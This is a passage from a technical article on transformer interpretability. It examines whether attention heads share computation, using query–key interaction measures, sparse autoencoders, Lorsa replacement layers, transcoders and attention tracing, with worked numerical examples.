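$$W_{QK}^h = \Big(\sum_c u_c^h v_c^\top\Big)^{\!\top} \Big(\sum_k u_k^h v_k^\top\Big) = \sum_c \sum_k v_c \,\big(u_c^h \cdot u_k^h\big)\, v_k^\top .$$

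Each term is the product of the response to $v_c$ at the attending position, the response to $v_k$ at the attended position, and $u_c^h \cdot u_k^h$. The vectors $v_c$ and $v_k$ are the same for every head, so only $u_c^h \cdot u_k^h$ differs between heads. In layer 1, all six heads use the same 720 pairs, but each head assigns its own strength to each pair.

With RoPE, the number becomes $u_c^h \cdot R_\tau u_k^h$ and depends on the offset $\tau$. If the two slices have lengths $a_p$ and $b_p$ within plane $p$ of the head's 64 rotating planes, and an angle $\phi_p$ between them at offset 0, then

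$$u_c^h \cdot R_\tau u_k^h = \sum_p a_p b_p \cos(\theta_p \tau + \phi_p) ,$$

where $\theta_p$ is the plane's speed of rotation. The strength of a pair is therefore a sum of waves over distance. Suppose the slices have length 1 in each of three planes, which turn by 1, 0.5 and 0.2 radians per token, and line up exactly at offset 1. The sum is 3.0 at offset 1, 2.4 at offset 2, 1.0 at offset 3 and −0.1 at offset 4. Fixed weights can favour recent tokens in this way. If the slices lie mostly in slowly turning planes, the strength hardly changes with distance.

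### Static interaction strength

Bushnaq and colleagues turn this number into a measure that needs almost no data, the static interaction strength:

$$S^h(c,k,\tau) = \big(\varepsilon_c \|v_c\|\, u_c^h\big) \cdot R_\tau \big(\varepsilon_k \|v_k\|\, u_k^h\big) .$$

The lengths $\|v_c\|$ and $\|v_k\|$ serve the same purpose as in the per-head norm. The factors $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_k$, each 1 or −1, are needed because reversing both vectors of a subcomponent leaves its matrix unchanged but flips the sign of $u_c^h \cdot u_k^h$. The factor $\varepsilon_c$ is the sign of the average response $v_c \cdot x$ over the tokens where subcomponent $c$ is causally important.

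With these corrections, $S^h$ is the amount the pair would add to the score if both inputs were unit vectors pointing along the reading vectors in their usual direction. A positive value normally means more attention.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that some subcomponents do one job when their response is positive and another when it is negative. The sign correction can fail for such a subcomponent because the average gives the right sign only for the more prominent job.

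### Data-dependent interaction strength

On actual text, the pair contributes

$$D_{ij}^h(c,k) = (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u_c^h \cdot R_\tau u_k^h\big)\,(v_k \cdot x_j), \qquad \tau = i - j ,$$

to the score between positions $i$ and $j$. This is the data-dependent interaction strength. It needs no sign correction, because the responses carry their own signs. Summing it over all pairs gives the attention score $s_{ij}^h$, apart from terms that involve the remainders. The sum is exact because scores are linear in the query and in the key, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses the same linearity to divide scores among features of the activations.

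In this invented example, two heads have two dimensions each, and we ignore rotation. We pair one query subcomponent, Q, with two key subcomponents, K1 and K2.

| | Slice in head A | Slice in head B |
|---|---|---|
| Q | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| K1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| K2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Q and K1 have a dot product of 2 in head A and 1 in head B, while Q and K2 have a dot product of 0 in head A and 2 in head B. Q's response to the current token is 1. The current token can attend to token X, where K1's response is 2 and K2's is 0, or to token Y, where both responses are 1.

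| | Head A, token X | Head A, token Y | Head B, token X | Head B, token Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Q–K1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| From Q–K2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Attention weight | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Weight if Q–K1 added nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Examining query–key pairs can reveal a shared influence on two heads that comparing their attention patterns would miss. For example, head A attends mostly to X and head B mostly to Y, but Q–K1 increases both heads' attention to X. Head B attends mostly to Y only because Q–K2 has a stronger effect.

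Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, published an interactive version of the study. Readers can choose which pairs to include and see what attention pattern those pairs would produce in each head of the real model.

### What standardising hides

Bushnaq and colleagues standardise the static strengths before comparing heads. For each head, they subtract the mean $\mu_h$ from every value and divide the result by the standard deviation $\sigma_h$, both computed over all pairs and offsets. They argue that differences in scale or average between heads are irrelevant because each head has its own softmax.

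Standardising interaction strengths within each head removes differences in scale that affect attention. Adding the same constant to all of a query's scores leaves the softmax output unchanged, but multiplying the scores changes it. Suppose all interactions in head A are ten times as strong as in head B, and one pair of parts favours the previous token over the only alternative by 3 in head A and by 0.3 in head B. If nothing else affects the scores, head A gives the previous token 95% of its attention and head B gives it 57%. After standardising, the pair looks equally strong in both heads.

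Unstandardised pair strengths are directly comparable across heads as contributions to scores, because they have no arbitrary scale to remove. The rescaling that distorts per-head norms doesn't affect the dot products between query and key slices, and the responses $v_c \cdot x_i$ and $v_k \cdot x_j$ are the same for all heads. If a pair's strength at some offset is ten times as large in head A as in head B, the pair therefore adds ten times as much to head A's score on every input. Equal contributions can still move attention by different amounts, depending on what else is in the score.

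Subtracting the mean from every pair strength is safer but not entirely harmless, because it can shift different tokens' scores by different amounts. Suppose one key subcomponent responds to token X and three respond to token Y, each with a strength of 1, and the mean is also 1. Subtracting the mean lowers X's score by 1 and Y's by 3, which changes how attention is split between them.

The standard deviation also depends on which pairs are in the list. If a head's strengths average 0 and we add an equal number of pairs with strength 0, the standard deviation falls by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so every original pair appears 41% stronger relative to it. The calculation gives a pair that matters once in a million tokens the same weight as one that matters at nearly every token.

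Within one head, standardising preserves the ranking of the pairs and the shape of each pair's curve over distance. Standardised values can therefore support a claim that a pair favours recent tokens in several heads, but not that it affects those heads equally. They also put each contribution in proportion to the others in its head, which is useful because a contribution of 3 may be decisive where other pairs contribute 1 and negligible where they contribute 30. Showing the raw values beside the standardised ones would keep both the absolute and relative sizes.

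### Three behaviours in layer 1

Bushnaq and colleagues used the two measures to study three attention behaviours. The table combines their descriptions of the six heads. These descriptions are based mainly on plots and on patterns in individual texts.

| Head | Previous token (316 with 329) | Text boundaries (316 with 119) | "It is", "there is" (308 with 218 and 485) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least weak | A few tokens back | Almost none |
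| 1 | Strongest | A boundary token attends to itself | Almost none |
| 2 | At least weak | Weak, very recent tokens only | Almost none |
| 3 | At least weak | Fewer kinds of boundary, mostly nearby | Strongest |
| 4 | Little or none | Many tokens back | Almost none |
| 5 | At least weak | A few tokens back | Some |

**Previous token.** Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 interact most strongly at short offsets and weakly or negatively at longer ones. The same pattern appears in head 1 and several others. Because both subcomponents are necessary at nearly every token, their interaction depends little on the text's content. If both responses were constant, the pair's contribution would depend only on distance. Adding the same amount at every distance would then have no effect, so only the change in contribution with distance would affect attention.

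Bushnaq and colleagues call this strong observational evidence that the two subcomponents compute previous-token attention across heads, and ablating 316 supports its role. But pairs that are always active, like this one, are the hardest to interpret. In an online discussion of the work, one of them guessed that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in a layer if all of them were active at every token. Any head that attends by position needs some constant signal in its queries and keys, and several heads could get that signal from the same direction in the residual stream. VPD would then tend to merge their slices into one subcomponent, even if the heads otherwise did different things.

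**Text boundaries.** Key subcomponent 119 responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks, dollar signs in mathematical text, and a few common words such as "the" and "and". It is causally important at 16% of tokens. Its partner is again query subcomponent 316, which is active at nearly every token, but the pair contributes only where there is a boundary. The vast majority of attention scores in the layer seem to involve 316 or 329.

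Head 4 keeps attending to boundary tokens at long distances, while the other heads do so only at shorter ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that other pairs may outcompete this pair in those heads. The previous-token pair is an obvious candidate, since head 4 is the only head in the layer where that pair has little influence. If so, the boundary rule could be much the same in several heads, and their ranges would differ because of what else each head does.

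The pair's static interaction is strongest at longer offsets in multiple heads, including head 1. Yet Bushnaq and colleagues also describe head 1 as increasing a boundary token's attention to itself, which is offset 0. They do not explain how these two findings fit together.

Query subcomponent 308, which responds to linking verbs such as "is", interacts most strongly with key subcomponents 218 and 485. Subcomponent 218 responds to "it", while 485 responds most to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both interactions are strongest in head 3 and weaker in head 5. For 218, the data-dependent strength is close to zero in the other four heads.

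This result shows that the decomposition and the measure can both place a behaviour largely in one head, so something else must explain why the previous-token and boundary pairs are spread so widely across heads. If every pair had appeared in every head, the spread might have come from the decomposition or the measure.

The pairs are crude detectors. Subcomponent 218 helps to match "it is" both in "It is unusual", where "it" refers to nothing, and in "It is mine", where "it" refers to something. The pair with 218 can also make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two keys partly overlap. In "make it probable", for example, the pair with 218 matches the "it" but the pair with 485 does not. Two pairs can therefore overlap inside one head, which is different from overlap between heads.

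### What the heads read and write

Finding the same pair in several heads establishes something about where they attend. What they move from there depends on their OV circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues compare these by forming two matrices for each head:

$$M_{\text{read}}^h = W_{OV}^{h\top} W_{OV}^h , \qquad M_{\text{write}}^h = W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^{h\top} .$$

The first records which directions of the residual stream the head reads and how strongly, and the second does the same for the directions it writes. To compare heads A and B, one multiplies matching entries of their matrices, adds up the products and divides by the sizes of the two matrices:

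$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_{m,n} M_{mn}^A M_{mn}^B}{\|M^A\|\,\|M^B\|} .$$

The similarity is 1 if the two heads read the same directions in the same proportions, and 0 if every direction one head reads is perpendicular to every direction the other reads. In three dimensions, a head that reads dimensions 1 and 2 equally has a similarity of 0.5 with one that reads dimensions 2 and 3 equally.

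Some directions hardly vary in real activations, so agreement along them matters little. The data-weighted version therefore finds the main axes along which the layer's inputs vary and scales each by the amount of variation. If the inputs in the three-dimensional example varied only along dimension 2, the similarity would rise to 1, because both heads would then read all the information in the inputs. The comparison can also use only tokens where a chosen key subcomponent is causally important. This makes almost no difference for subcomponent 329, which is nearly always important, but it is useful for 119.

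Unrelated heads also overlap, so the similarity needs a baseline. For two random matrices of the size of one head's value matrix, without data weighting, Bushnaq and colleagues derive an expected similarity of about

$$\frac{128}{768 + 128 + 1} \approx 0.143 ,$$

and a simulation with 1,000 pairs of matrices gave the same number. With data weighting there is no such formula, so they simulate random matrices scaled by the same axes of variation. That baseline can be higher, since unrelated heads are bound to overlap when the inputs vary in only a few directions.

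The baseline uses one random matrix per head, whereas an OV circuit is the product of two. For products of two random matrices, the same kind of calculation gives a baseline of about $128/(768 + 2 \cdot 128) = 0.125$. The simulated data-weighted baseline has the same mismatch, but how much this affects its value is unknown. Similarities slightly below the baseline are therefore not good evidence that heads avoid reading the same information.

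The five heads involved in previous-token attention had read similarities close to the baseline or slightly below it, and write similarities close to it or slightly above. The directions that heads 0 and 2 read overlapped with head 1's about as much as expected by chance, while those that heads 3 and 5 read were much less similar to head 1's. Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the heads' OV matrices directly, which tests whether two heads send the same inputs to the same outputs. Only the matrices of heads 1 and 2 were more similar to each other than random matrices are, although these two heads seem to write to quite different subspaces. The researchers consider these effects very weak and conclude only tentatively that the heads carry different information.

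On tokens where 119 is important, the heads again read from subspaces that are not very similar, but the subspaces they write to are somewhat more similar than chance would predict. A second comparison suggests instead that the heads have more in common in what they read than in what they write. For each head, Bushnaq and colleagues list the five value subcomponents most aligned with what it reads from these tokens and the five output subcomponents most aligned with what it writes. Two value subcomponents appear on all six heads' lists. One responds to punctuation and symbols, and the other distinguishes function words such as "of" from content words. The six value lists contain 10 different subcomponents in total, while the six output lists contain 18, and none of head 1's five output subcomponents is on another head's list.

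By this count, the heads share more of what they read than of what they write, the reverse of the subspace result. Both results can be correct, because the lists cover only the most strongly aligned subcomponents, while the similarity covers all directions and compares the total with chance. But together they make it hard to say that the heads simply split a boundary token's content between them.

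### One computation or only shared routing?

Several heads in layer 1 appear to share a rule for where to attend but move largely different information. Whether this counts as one computation depends on what later layers do with the information.

If later layers need a broad description of the previous token, there is a good case for treating the five heads that supply it as one computation. Five heads that read different directions can move up to 640 of the 768 dimensions, compared with 128 for one head. The work would then be split because each head has limited width, and removing any one of them would leave the description incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest this extra capacity as one possible reason for the split.

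However, chance-level overlap doesn't show that training divided the information, because five random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would almost certainly also cover 640 dimensions between them. Similarities far below chance would suggest a division of labour and those far above it would suggest redundancy, but most of the measured values are too close to chance to favour either.

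Alternatively, the heads may use one routing rule for several unrelated jobs. An example from layer 3 shows how general such a rule can be. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced part of this prediction to a value subcomponent that carries information about "princess" being female to the next position. The query and key subcomponents on this path are active almost everywhere, as part of general previous-token attention. After "The prince lost", the subcomponents that carry femaleness are absent from the traced path. The same routing applies to any noun in that position, but the content it moves depends on the noun. If different heads supply different content to different later computations, they share little beyond the routing rule.

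Models can also work well when heads share routing by design. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) reports that heads learn redundant query and key projections, and proposes learning one common set that each head weights in its own way. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), a review, this can make the projections much smaller while preserving accuracy. Ordinary attention is a special case in which each projection has weight in only one head, so any layer can be written in this form, whether or not its heads share computation. If fewer projections are enough, that is evidence that the heads overlap in what they use for routing. They may still attend to different tokens, because each head can weight the common projections differently.

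Two heads can share a result even when their subspace similarity is low. Suppose each head writes 128 directions with equal strength, and the heads have one direction in common while all the others are perpendicular. Their write similarity is 1/128, or about 0.008, far below the random baseline. But if the shared direction represents "the next word is a name", both heads add to the same feature, and later layers may need both contributions. Comparing whole subspaces would miss this, so finding it requires looking at particular features or intervening on the heads.

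## Evidence from features in the activations

Researchers can look for heads that contribute to the same feature by finding features in the model's activations and then measuring how much each head adds to each feature on real text.

### Splitting a feature by head

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Its encoder computes a strength for every direction, and most strengths are zero. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training penalises both the error in this sum and the use of many directions. The directions are called features, and ideally each one comes to stand for one recognisable thing, such as "this text is about pets".

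Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to attention layers in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and a two-layer model called GELU-2L. They trained each autoencoder on the stacked vector of head results $r_i^1, r_i^2, \dots$, before the output matrix combines them. The encoder's reading vector for a feature therefore has a separate slice $w^h$ for each head, and the feature's strength at position $i$ is

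$$f_i = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_h w^h \cdot r_i^h\Big) ,$$

where $b$ is a constant. The sum splits the strength exactly into one contribution per head, apart from the constant and the step that sets negative values to zero. Because each $r_i^h$ is itself a weighted sum of values, one can also split a contribution by the token it came from, if the attention pattern stays fixed.

The split is exact, but it doesn't determine how much the feature depends on each head. Suppose three heads contribute 0.5 each, so each supplies a third of the sum. If $b = 0$, removing one head lowers the feature's strength from 1.5 to 1.0. If $b = -1$, removing one head lowers it from 0.5 to zero.

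Kissane and colleagues also use a cruder measure that needs only the decoder. They cut each feature's direction into one slice per head and divide the length of each slice by the total length of all slices. Like the per-head norm of a subcomponent, this measure depends on each head's arbitrary scale. If rescaling made a head's results ten times as large, errors in that head would count 100 times as much when training an autoencoder on them, so the autoencoder might learn different features.

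### Three heads and the word "Which"

In one case study, an early result from the very small model GELU-2L, Kissane and colleagues examined a second-layer feature that is active in questions starting with "Which" and raises the logit of the question mark. Over 10 million tokens, three heads each explained more than 10% of the variance in the feature's strength. "Which" tokens accounted for over half of the variance, and for over 95% among strengths above 2. Together, the heads seem to carry the information that a "Which" occurred earlier.

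The spread of the "Which" feature over several heads is evidence that they share one function. Another feature in the same layer predicts "board" when earlier text makes it the likely continuation, and a single induction head explained 94% of that feature's variance. The method can therefore attribute a feature almost entirely to one head, so it doesn't spread every feature over several.

A head can be necessary for a feature even if it explains none of the feature's variance. Suppose the constant is −2.5, head A always contributes 2, and head B contributes either 0 or 1. The feature is active only when B contributes 1, so B explains all the variance and A explains none, but without A the feature would never be active. A head can also explain much of the variance without being necessary, if later layers need only a small part of the feature's strength.

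When heads' contributions rise and fall together, even each head's share of the variance depends partly on convention. If two heads always both contribute 0 or both contribute 1, their total is 0 or 2. The variance of the total is four times the variance of either head, and half of it comes from their covariance, which belongs to neither head alone.

Kissane and colleagues tested whether the features matter to the model. When they replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version, GELU-2L kept 87% of the reduction in prediction loss that the layer provides compared with setting its output to zero. For the layers of GPT-2 small, the figure ranged from 76% to 99%. When they removed the "board" feature, 82% of the resulting increase in loss came from places where "board" was the right next token, as expected. These results support the features as descriptions of what the layer computes,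 but they don't show whether the "Which" feature needs all three heads.

### Different heads, one answer

Heads can also contribute to the same result by doing different things. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how language models, mainly Pythia-2.8b, complete sentences such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They used direct logit attribution, which measures how much a head's output adds to the logit of each possible next token. They then split these amounts by whether the head took the information from the subject ("The Colosseum") or the relation ("is in the country of").

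They call a head a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution comes from the subject as from the relation. A relation head has the opposite ratio, and a mixed head lies in between. Subject heads promote facts about the Colosseum, while relation heads promote many countries regardless of the subject. In an invented example with one head of each kind, the right answer wins because both heads promote it:

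| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither head's output alone is enough to decide between its two candidates. MLP layers help in much the same way as relation heads, by promoting many answers of the right kind. The subject heads promote attributes of the subject even when they are irrelevant to the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball".

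In the study by Chughtai and colleagues, several heads add up to one answer, but they perform different computations and often sit in different layers. This is stronger evidence that the heads share an output than that they share a single step. The study's definition requires the components to have different effects on the logits, which excludes identical copies that only make the model more confident. Mixed heads also perform two functions in one head, fetching one contribution from the subject and another from the relation.

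As a causal check, Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the leading relation heads with outputs from other prompts. Performance didn't fall on average, which supports their claim that the outputs of these heads don't depend on the subject. But a head that promotes every country would also do so on the other prompts, so the test doesn't show whether the model's performance depends on that head.

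### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

An autoencoder finds features in what the heads have already computed, and doesn't explain why they attended where they did. Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, tries to recover the attention step as well. He and colleagues replace a whole attention layer with thousands of much simpler heads, which they hope will each do one job. To avoid confusion with the original heads, they are called units here. At each position, the replacement layer works as follows:

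1. Each unit computes queries, keys and an attention pattern $A_{ij}$ in the usual way.
2. It reads one number from every position, $v_j = w_v \cdot x_j$, where an ordinary head reads a whole vector.
3. It averages these numbers with its attention weights to get its activation, $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
4. The layer keeps only the units with the largest activations and sets the others to zero.
5. Each remaining unit writes its activation times one fixed direction, and the layer adds up the results.

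| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Units per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Units kept per token | 64 | 128 |

In Pythia-160M, the units share queries and keys in groups of 64, so units in the same group attend in exactly the same way and differ only in what they read and write. He et al. saved parameters this way because narrower queries and keys made the imitation much worse. Performance also fell sharply when there were fewer sets of queries and keys than original heads. This is mild evidence that the original heads don't simply repeat each other's attention patterns, since a layer of duplicate heads could be imitated with fewer sets.

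Training minimises the squared difference between the replacement's output and the original layer's output on the same input. He and colleagues trained a replacement for every layer of both models, using 800 million tokens of text per model. In one comparison, the replacement left about 11% of the variance in a Pythia layer's output unexplained. This rose slightly to 12.4% when they forced the replacement to use the original heads' query and key weights. The units therefore seem to learn attention patterns that no single original head has.

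### How many units are spread over heads

The units are defined without reference to the original heads, so He and colleagues match units to heads afterwards by comparing their outputs. They express each head's output as a combination of the units' outputs, which gives that head's contribution to every unit. The units' output directions generally aren't perpendicular, so the calculation has to find a combination that adds up to the head's output.

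Suppose unit 1 writes (1, 0) and unit 2 writes (0.6, 0.8). If head A writes (1, 0.8), which is 0.4 times unit 1 plus unit 2, and head B writes (0.6, 0), which is 0.6 times unit 1, then head A supplies all of unit 2 and 40% of unit 1, and head B supplies the other 60% of unit 1.

He and colleagues average these contributions over more than a million tokens. For each unit, they then count the smallest number of original heads whose contributions together exceed 90%. A unit is spread if it needs more than one. They report this result only for Pythia-160M:

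| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | About half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

He and colleagues say in their main text that about 25% of the units are spread across several heads, but their more detailed breakdown implies about half. The 25% figure would match either the units that need exactly two heads or those that need three or more, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

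The 90% threshold also affects the result. If one head supplies 85% of a unit and five others supply 3% each, the unit counts as spread over three heads, although most of it comes from one. A unit with 91% in one head and 9% in another counts as belonging to one head, even if the 9% is essential. We would need the full distribution of shares, and the result for different thresholds, to know how many units depend on several heads.

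The matching uses only outputs, so it doesn't show that the original heads attend to the same tokens as the unit. Two heads could write along a unit's output direction after attending to different tokens. The single attention pattern that Lorsa gives the unit might then be a blend of the two heads' patterns that matches neither.

### Does the replacement describe the original layer?

As one of several validations, He et al. asked GPT-4o to explain Lorsa units from examples of their activity and then to predict that activity on other text. They did the same for autoencoder features in Pythia-160M. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no clear difference in the other 15.

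They also searched for known behaviours by removing units and following the effect through the MLP layers and the residual stream, but not through other attention heads. They found units for induction, for copying names and for continuing sequences such as numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found units for arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", three units respond to the first number. One responds most strongly to numbers between 27 and 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

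These results make it likely that many units capture something the model really does. But the removals act on the replacement's units, so they can't show that the original function depends on every head matched to a unit. For example, the induction unit for "you" lies almost equally in heads 0 and 7 of layer 5, but when He and colleagues measured the original heads' effects on induction in general, head 0 scored 4.00 and head 7 only 0.62. These findings can both be correct, because "you" is only one of many words that induction can predict. Equal shares of one unit's output therefore don't show how much each head matters for induction in general.

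Training is also difficult, and He and colleagues acknowledge that most Lorsa units are never active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) suggests that part of the problem is random starting weights, which aren't matched to the limited set of directions that attention layers use. Starting each group of units in the directions used by one original head greatly reduced the number of inactive units and improved the imitation. This starting method also offers a way to check whether units are really spread across heads. If units that start in one head's directions still end up divided among several heads, the division is less likely to be an accident of training. If they mostly stay with one head, the original estimate of the spread would look less secure.

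### Merging and splitting functions

A replacement that imitates a layer perfectly may still divide the work differently. Lorsa units and autoencoder features each write along a single direction, so a function that copies many different words has to appear as many units or features. Kissane and colleagues found 586 features in GELU-2L that drew mainly on one induction head, and 450 of them passed a further test for predicting a particular word by induction. We could count that head as performing one general function, copying, or hundreds of functions, one for each word.

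Splitting a function into many units skews any percentage of units. Suppose a model has one copying function in a single head and one small function spread over two heads. A replacement might use 100 units for the first and one for the second, so only about 1% of the units would be spread over two heads, even though half of the functions are. If the copying function were spread over two heads and the small function were in one, the percentage would be about 99%.

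A replacement can also merge functions that should be kept apart. Heads 1 and 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small are both induction heads and look redundant. After examining the features associated with each, Kissane and colleagues suspected that head 1 needs a longer match, so if the earlier text contains "A B C", it should respond more strongly to "A B" than to "B" alone. They then tested this without the autoencoder.

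On repeated sequences of random tokens, head 1's attention to the token after the match rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once at least two tokens matched. Head 5 already reached 0.7 with a single match. On ordinary text, the researchers changed a token so that only one still matched. Head 1's attention to the token it would have copied fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43 after the change. Both heads could contribute to a feature for "C comes next" even though head 1 needs a longer match, so looking only at that output feature would make them seem more alike than they are.

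Parameter decomposition avoids some of these problems by dividing the model's own weights instead of training a substitute. But as the earlier sections showed, it can also merge several functions into one part or split one function across several parts.

### Allowing one head or several

Anthropic's 2025 update on attention compares descriptions of the same layer with and without sharing. Jermyn and colleagues first tried a replacement layer with many heads, somewhat like Lorsa. It produced some interpretable heads, but the results were messy and the training was hard to improve. They then tried multi-token transcoders, which keep the original attention patterns and learn how to combine them.

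A multi-token transcoder detects features at each position and moves them to other positions. Each feature has a weight $\ell^h$ for each original head, and it moves according to the weighted sum of the heads' attention patterns, $\sum_h \ell^h A_{ij}^h$. At the destination, a decoder turns the result into an output vector. Anthropic's toy model with five attention functions and two heads has the same kind of mixing across heads.

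Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer language model, and trained others in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, the restricted transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features per position. The single-head features were also harder to interpret and much more often attended between tokens with no obvious connection.

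This comparison gives more direct evidence than a count of Lorsa units that one function is spread over several heads, because it measures what the description loses when it rules out sharing. Jermyn and colleagues call it a "moderate update" towards attention superposition. That seems reasonable, since the unrestricted transcoder is also more flexible. If one head moves a feature to the next token and another moves it to the end of the sentence, the restricted transcoder needs two features, while a single unrestricted feature can cover both movements even if they serve unrelated purposes.

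Jermyn and colleagues also looked for sharing across layers. They trained an autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They consider this significant evidence that attention representations span layers. It is weaker evidence of shared computation, because heads in the two layers can read the same feature from the residual stream and use it for different things. A joint autoencoder would still use fewer active features in that case, since it would represent the common feature only once.

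### Tracing scores to features and edges to heads

Neither the transcoders nor the autoencoders explain why a head attends to a particular token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by writing the residual stream at the query and key positions as sums of features. The attention score then expands into one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, like the subcomponent pairs in the previous section, plus terms for the parts of the residual stream that the features miss.

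They combine this with graphs that trace how one feature influences another. If source feature $s$ at position $j$ has strength $a_s$ and direction $f_s$, and target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer has strength $a_t$ and direction $f_t$, head $h$ contributes

$$a_s\, a_t\, \left(f_t^\top W_{OV}^h f_s\right) A_{ij}^h$$

to the connection, or edge, between them. Suppose both strengths are 1. If the product in brackets is 0.5 in head A and 0.2 in head B, and their attention weights are 0.8 and 0.5, the contributions are 0.4 and 0.1. Head A then carries 80% of what the two heads pass along this edge. The calculation treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't predict what would happen if we removed a head and others changed their attention.

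Kamath and colleagues tested their explanations on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt contains "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that carry information about "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers weakened the feature for aunts' and uncles' names on the "Sally" token, but only where selected heads used it to compute where to attend. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

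Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many. This is causal evidence that one function is spread over many heads, but not that all of those heads are necessary. The researchers suspect that later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, so some of the heads may matter only after an intervention.

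In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Some heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, while discordance heads do so when the two don't match. When the researchers weakened a feature for "yellow" in the input to these heads and strengthened one for "red", the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of even one such head could change the answer, and scaling up several together had a stronger effect.

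One head can therefore be sufficient if its output is large enough, but at normal strength it may still need the others. Kamath and colleagues suggest, but haven't shown, that different concordance heads check different aspects of a statement. If so, the function is divided among several heads. The same heads also help to judge "18+5=23", so each may have two functions or one general function of checking whether things fit together.

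The score terms don't show how the softmax weighs a token's score against those of other tokens. Kamath and colleagues inspect the competing scores by hand, because their method has no automatic way to identify the important ones.

### One head with three behaviours

Anthropic's tool for examining individual heads has produced clearer evidence of the opposite pattern, many functions in one head. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring the length of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, it had three behaviours:

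- From a line break, it attends to an earlier line break. This is the behaviour already known.
- From the end of a year, it attends to the start. The model divides 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- From the end of a long word, it attends to an earlier part, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

Luger and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each. They treat this analysis as a way to generate hypotheses, since high-variance directions may not affect attention. A stronger test would build three heads, one for each behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original head.

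Kissane and colleagues had already suggested that this pattern is common. They inspected the ten features most strongly associated with each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and all ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They concluded that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. As a check, they chose one head in layer 10 that seemed to both copy digits and complete web addresses. Removing it reduced performance on both tasks more than removing any other head in the layer.

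Judging whether a head's jobs are unrelated can be difficult, however. Luger and colleagues examined another head that helps the model choose an answer to multiple-choice questions. It also acts in dialogues and sentiment classification, using different features each time, but it always seems to attend to content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it. Their best guess is that this is one general function, though they aren't fully convinced.

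None of this requires several heads to share a function. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. But a head can write different results in different directions, so later layers can distinguish them from that head's output alone. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the head with three behaviours works alone in this way.

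Luger and colleagues suspect that some functions are spread over several heads, but write that they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". This is more cautious than Anthropic's 2025 update, which reported significant evidence of attention superposition. The two statements are compatible, because the transcoder results concern how well thousands of features describe a layer, whereas Luger and colleagues want a particular case they can fully understand. They also require that the behaviour be hard to interpret in any one head and become clear only when several are viewed together. They therefore don't count a group of heads that jointly track line breaks, because each head makes sense separately.

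That standard is stricter than the one for distributed computation, where a result must depend on several heads but each head's part may be easy to understand. The "Which" feature is a plausible example of distributed computation. Kissane and colleagues show that three heads contribute to it, but they don't remove the heads in their case study to test whether the feature, or the question mark it helps to predict, depends on all three.

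## Removing parts and heads to test for sharing

To find out whether the "Which" feature needs all three of its heads, a researcher has to change what the heads do and observe the effect on the feature or the prediction. The interpretation depends on what replaces the removed signal and on whether the researcher removes it from one head or several at once.

### What to put in place of a removed signal

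Later layers always receive some value from a head, so removing the head's contribution means replacing its output with another value. Zero replacement uses zero, mean replacement uses the head's average output over many texts, and resampling uses the head's output on a different text.

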